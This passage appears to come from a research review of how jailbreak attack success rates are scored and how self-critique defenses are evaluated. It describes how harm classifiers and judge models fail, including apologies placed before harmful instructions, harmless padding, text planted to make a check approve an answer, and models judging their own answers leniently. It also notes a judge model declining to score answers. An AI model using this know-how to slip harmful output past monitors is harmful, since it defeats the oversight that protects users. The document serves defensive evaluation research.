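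The simplest scorer is a list of refusal phrases. Brown and colleagues used this method, counting an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the phrases. A phrase list takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it ignores everything else in the answer. In the test by Wan and colleagues, it missed 7 of the 48 harmful answers and wrongly counted 27 others as harmful. Some lists are also very broad. The one in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) includes "It's important to note", which a model could easily write in the middle of complete instructions for something dangerous. *SafeSteer* (2026) still uses a phrase list, alongside a prompted model.

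A trained classifier reads the whole answer, but its error rate can vary widely between sets of answers. Gao (2026) found in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that the classifier released with *HarmBench* (2024) missed about 3% of harmful answers in a set built to validate it. The same classifier missed 12% in a test by Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) in *Know Thy Judge*, and 44% (21 of 48) in the test by Wan and colleagues. The rates differ partly because the studies defined harm differently. Most of the Llama 3 answers the classifier missed in the test by Wan and colleagues were fake news, fake reviews or other misinformation.

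Classifiers can also mistake a refusal for a harmful answer. OpenAI's moderation service, which read only the answer, flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the annotator considered harmless. At least 32 of them contained refusal phrases, and most responded to requests about bombs or other weapons. A defense that explains its refusals could look worse under this scorer than one that returns a short stock refusal.

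Researchers can prompt a model to judge answers by any definition of harm they choose. In the study by Wan and colleagues, a GPT-4o prompt that stated its criteria agreed best with the human labels. But the measured attack success rate depends on details that papers often omit. When GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only scores of 5 did.

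Prompted models also sometimes refuse to score answers. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to judge 34 of 800 request-answer pairs, so a person labeled them. Software that recorded a missing verdict as "not harmful" would have lowered the measured rate of harmful answers without anyone noticing.

Researchers usually judge other scoring methods against human labels, but human labelers need a definition of harm too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated scorers, counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Wan and colleagues used a similar rule for weapons and hacking, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. Their labels came from one annotator, who could judge whether computer code would run but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

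### When scoring errors can create a drop

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of these errors. Let α be the true attack success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the scorer recognizes, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. With one attempt per request, the expected result is:

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

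Suppose t is 0.90 and f is 0.05, and a defense lowers the true rate from 60% to 2%. The measured rate falls from 56% to 6.7%, a drop of 49 points instead of 58, so the defense looks slightly worse than it is. An imperfect scorer always has this effect if t and f stay the same, because the measured drop is the true drop multiplied by t − f.

A defense can change the answers in a way that changes the scorer's error rates. Suppose the defense does nothing to reduce harm, so the true rate stays at 60%, but it rewrites the answers in a style that lowers t to 0.20. The measured rate then falls from 56% to 14% entirely because of scoring error.

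Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both suggest multiplying the measured rate by the scorer's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful answers the scorer missed. Precision also falls as harmful answers become rarer. In the example where the defense works, precision is 96% before the defense and 27% after, so researchers can't apply the precision measured on the undefended model to the defended one.

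### Changes of attack, model and style

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how well scorers cope with different attacks, models and requests. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models using five methods, including plain requests, GCG and PAIR. A fine-tuned scorer called StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people labeled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They agreed that 1,437 were harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

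Four other scorers then judged a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Their average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy depended on the type of request and on which model wrote the answer. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to score raised average accuracy to 70%.

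These errors could reverse a comparison between attacks. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times in this study. In one comparison it had the highest attack success rate of all the methods, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for precision. With so many attempts, the scorer can eventually mislabel a failed attempt as a success.

The comparison to a coin flip is somewhat misleading, though. The test left out every answer that StrongREJECT had scored as safe, including the plain refusals that scorers rarely get wrong. A scorer whose labels always matched StrongREJECT's would flag every answer in the balanced subset and be right exactly half the time, however accurate it was on other answers.

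The errors still matter, because an attack success rate counts flagged answers. But the study mostly shows that scorers overstate the success of attacks. A defense would look stronger than it is if the scorer missed harmful answers, and the researchers had no labels for the ones StrongREJECT missed. They also didn't test any defended systems.

Eiras and colleagues looked more directly at missed harm. They gave four trained classifiers 100 answers, half of them harmful, and then had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles. A person confirmed that the rewriting had almost never changed whether an answer was harmful. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each classifier missed:

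| Classifier | Original answers | Rewritten as a story | Harmless text added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

Each answer is worth two points, so the small differences mean little. Rewriting the answers as bullet points barely affected any of the classifiers. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four on the original answers, but it missed every harmful answer once harmless text was placed around it. A good score on a standard validation set is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will work on answers that a defense has rewritten.

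### Apologies in front of harmful text

Defenses that rewrite answers are likely to produce apologies. Kim and colleagues, for example, told the model to begin each rewritten answer with a refusal. If harmful instructions follow the apology, a scorer that searches for refusal phrases will still count the answer as a refusal.

Gao tested whether other scorers do the same, using answers that each scorer had correctly identified as harmful. Adding one sentence of refusal to the start of each answer, and changing nothing else, reversed 0.4% of the verdicts by HarmBench's classifier and 39%, 83% and 88% of those by three prompted models. These were small open models with a prompt that Gao had not tuned, and the two highest figures come from only 47 and 16 answers, but the difference from the classifier is still very large. In a check of 80 reversed verdicts from this and similar tests, the refusal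 also misled a human annotator twice.

Larger models can have the same weakness. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 models to choose the safer of two answers that were identical except for an added apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version nearly every time. The effect was much smaller when the answers came from two different models, which is more realistic. Adding apologies to one model's answers then changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. One judge, Command R, preferred answers without the apology. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

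It is unclear how much this has affected published results on self-critique, because Gao added the refusals artificially and nobody seems to have measured how often a self-critique defense leaves harmful instructions in an answer that contains an apology. Researchers can avoid the problem with a better scoring rule. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), the scorer first decides whether the answer gives usable help toward the harmful goal. If it does, the answer counts as harmful even if it contains warnings or apologies or was cut off before the end.

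Scorers in some defense papers err in the other direction, mostly by flagging safe answers as harmful. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defense for models that process audio, compared a prompted scorer's labels with those of people who didn't know which answers came from the defended system. Out of 500 answers, the scorer wrongly flagged 43 safe ones and missed 3 harmful ones. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with people on about 95% of 97 answers, and all five of its errors were false alarms. Both papers conclude that their reported attack success rates are, if anything, too high. That is plausible, but the reported drops in those rates could also be too large if there were more false alarms on the undefended system.

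### A scorer that resembles the check

Almost any scorer will recognize the stock refusals of a defense that blocks answers, so the measured attack success rate depends on how the scorer judges the answers that the defense's check passed. If the scorer is the same model as the check and gets the same question, it should pass those answers too, and the measured rate will be close to zero no matter how many are harmful. Kim and colleagues came close to this by using one scoring model both to check answers and to measure attack success.

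In practice, the scorer usually has a different prompt from the self-critique defense and often runs on a different model, but it is unclear how much their errors still overlap. The most relevant experiment is *ADVERSA* (2026), in which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 scored jailbreak conversations, including their own. It covered only 15 conversations and did not settle whether models judge their own safety failures differently from those of other models.

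*ShallowDefend* (2026) compared a defended model's own safety decisions with verdicts from outside scorers. The model agreed with the scorers only moderately, about as well as they agreed with each other. This doesn't suggest that the model was unusually lenient toward itself, but it doesn't rule that out, because the comparison used correlations, which can be high even when one scorer is consistently more lenient than the others.

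Studies of other kinds of safety found more leniency when models judged their own answers. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had three models rate chatbot conversations for psychological safety. Gemini gave its own answers an average of 4.14, while Claude and GPT-5 gave the same answers 3.16. Gemini was also the most lenient judge overall, flagging failures in 9.7% of the crisis conversations it rated, compared with 30.8% for Claude, so its general leniency may explain some of the gap. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) adjusted for general leniency and still found that GPT-5.5 rated its own answers as appropriate about 11 percentage points more often than expected. The study had only 200 answers, however, so this could be chance.

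Models also make many of the same mistakes on factual tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider or family, because the judge and the model it was judging tended to choose the same wrong answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine misjudged the same 5% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. A second scorer therefore adds less reassurance than it seems to, even if it comes from another company.

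None of this shows how much a shared model lowers the attack success rate in a jailbreak test, and the effect could be small. But researchers can easily choose a scorer from another model family, so there isn't much reason to take the risk.

An adaptive attack on the check can also fool the scorer by accident. In one of the attacks by Brown and colleagues, the generator's answer contained text designed to make the check approve it. A prompted scorer would also read this text and might judge the answer harmless, so the experiment would record a successful attack as a failure. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring with a phrase list, which doesn't respond to instructions.

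Model judges can be manipulated. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried 15 attacks on models that graded the quality of work such as translations and code. The strongest attack raised the scores of deliberately poor translations about 95% of the time. When the judge had to choose between a poor translation and a good one, it failed to pick the good one about 51% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites this work as evidence about harmful outputs, but the judges were grading quality, and an attack counted as a success if it raised the score by more than any real improvement in quality. The numbers therefore shouldn't be applied to harm scorers.

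### One hundred answers under four rules

An invented example shows how these errors can combine. A defense that sometimes blocks and sometimes rewrites has produced 100 final answers to harmful requests. The table shows how many answers of each kind each of four scorers counts as successful attacks. The prompted model used as a scorer also runs the defense's check. The human scorers count usable harmful instructions as a success, whatever comes before them.

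| Final answer | Number | Phrase list | Trained classifier | Prompted model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal that describes the danger | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless general information, no refusal phrase | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Apology, then usable harmful instructions | 18 | 0 | 17 | 3 | 18 |
| Usable harmful instructions, no apology | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
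| **Attack success rate** | | **12%** | **32%** | **5%** | **24%** |

If the undefended rate were 80% under every rule, a paper could use the same answers to report that the defense stopped either 94% or 60% of otherwise successful attacks, depending on the rule. The phrase list also missed 18 harmful answers and wrongly counted 6 harmless ones. These errors partly canceled out, so its total is more accurate than its individual judgments.

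### Harmless traffic and the choice of cases

A perfect scorer can still give a misleading result if the test contains only attacks. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested defenses against false claims planted in web pages that a language model summarizes for a user. One defense, part of Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, prompts the model to check whether the retrieved pages support its own answer, rather than whether the answer is harmful.

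With Llama 4 Scout, this check reduced the attack success rate from 54.7% to 0.4%. It also blocked 98.4% of answers based on untampered pages, and accuracy fell from 82% to 2%. Blocking 98.4% of answers at random would have reduced the attack success rate to about 0.9%, so the check was hardly better than chance at finding attacks. With Qwen 3.5, it blocked 8 answers based on tampered pages and 12 based on untampered ones. Zheng and colleagues could see this only because they ran each question with both kinds of page.

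The choice of requests and answers can have a similar effect. Phute and colleagues kept only explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, which probably made their check look better. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from an earlier study of jailbreaks and found that some weren't harmful, such as those asking for tips on adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A check that sensibly allowed answers to harmless requests could look worse than one that blocked them, because its attack success rate would be higher.

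Researchers must also decide how to count answers that are garbled or that the scorer can't classify. Leaving them out shrinks the denominator of the attack success rate. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* keeps them in the total but counts them as neither refusals nor harmful answers, which at least prevents a broken model from looking like a safe one.

### The number of attempts and their cost

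Attack success rates can also differ because one experiment allowed more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% for a new attack on Llama 2 and 31% for GCG. The study counted the new attack as successful if any of 392 answers to a request succeeded, but allowed GCG only one answer per request.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 requests from the original study to a small version of Llama 2 with no jailbreak. The original study reported a success rate of about 31% with one answer per request. When they sampled 50 answers per request, using more random settings, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. That is close to the 88% reported for the best jailbreak in the original study, although the scorers were not identical. A defense tested with one attempt per request could therefore look far better than an equally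 good defense tested with 50.

More attempts also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful and the errors are independent, an attacker who gets only harmless answers has about a 39% chance of at least one false success within 50 attempts.

Counting attempts doesn't show what each one cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore plot the attack success rate against the computation used, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). They also report how much computation an attack needs, on average per request, to reach a 50% success rate. They tested three attacks with up to ten attempts per request, and these results are for HarmBench requests:

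| Model | Attack | Success rate after ten attempts | Trillions of operations to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | Prepared templates | 100% | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | GCG | 100% | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Prepared templates | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prepared templates | 94% | 22.8 |

Both attacks on Tulu 3 always succeeded within ten attempts, but GCG needed more than six times as much computation as the other attack to reach a 50% success rate. The stopping point can also change which model looks safer. With PAIR, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training was easier to attack than the ordinary version at low attack budgets and harder at high ones.

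Reporting attack success against the computation used is useful, but it requires care with self-critique. Larger models use more computation per query, which explains at least part of the difference between the two Qwen2.5 models. Adding a check also adds computation to every attempt, even if the check never blocks anything, and with a hosted model the company pays for it. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test defended systems or attacks that adapt to a defense, and they relied on a single prompted scorer. For someone attacking a public product, the number of attempts before the company closes the account may matter more than the computation.

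### The minimum a paper has to report

Both Wan and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating what counts as harm. Like Gao, they also recommend checking how accurate the scorer is. A test of a self-critique defense needs more than this. For a drop in the attack success rate to count as evidence of robustness, a paper should report at least:

- **Both parts of the rate.** This means the generator's compliance rate under each attack and the check's pass rate on the harmful answers, with the number of answers behind each.
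- **The scoring rule.** It should specify how the scorer treats harmful text after an apology, the scorer's model and prompt, any cutoff, and whether the check uses a related model.
- **The scorer's errors on defended answers.** People who don't know which system wrote an answer should label samples from both the defended and the undefended system, including answers that the scorer considered harmless.
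- **The false positive rate.** The check needs the same settings on harmless requests as it had during the attacks.
- **What the test left out.** This includes discarded requests and answers, and what happened when the scorer gave no verdict.
- **The attacker's knowledge and budget.** The paper should give the number of attempts per request and the approximate computing cost, and include at least one serious attempt to defeat the check itself. The main result should be the success rate of the best attack, not the average.
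- **What the check read.** The researchers should confirm that this was the text the attacker sent.

The human sample has to be large enough to support the claim, but it doesn't have to be enormous. If people read 60 randomly chosen answers that the scorer marked harmless and find no harm, about 5% of all the answers marked harmless could still be harmful. Ruling out a share above 1% takes about 300 answers. Nobody has to read the stock refusals, so even a small research team can manage the work.
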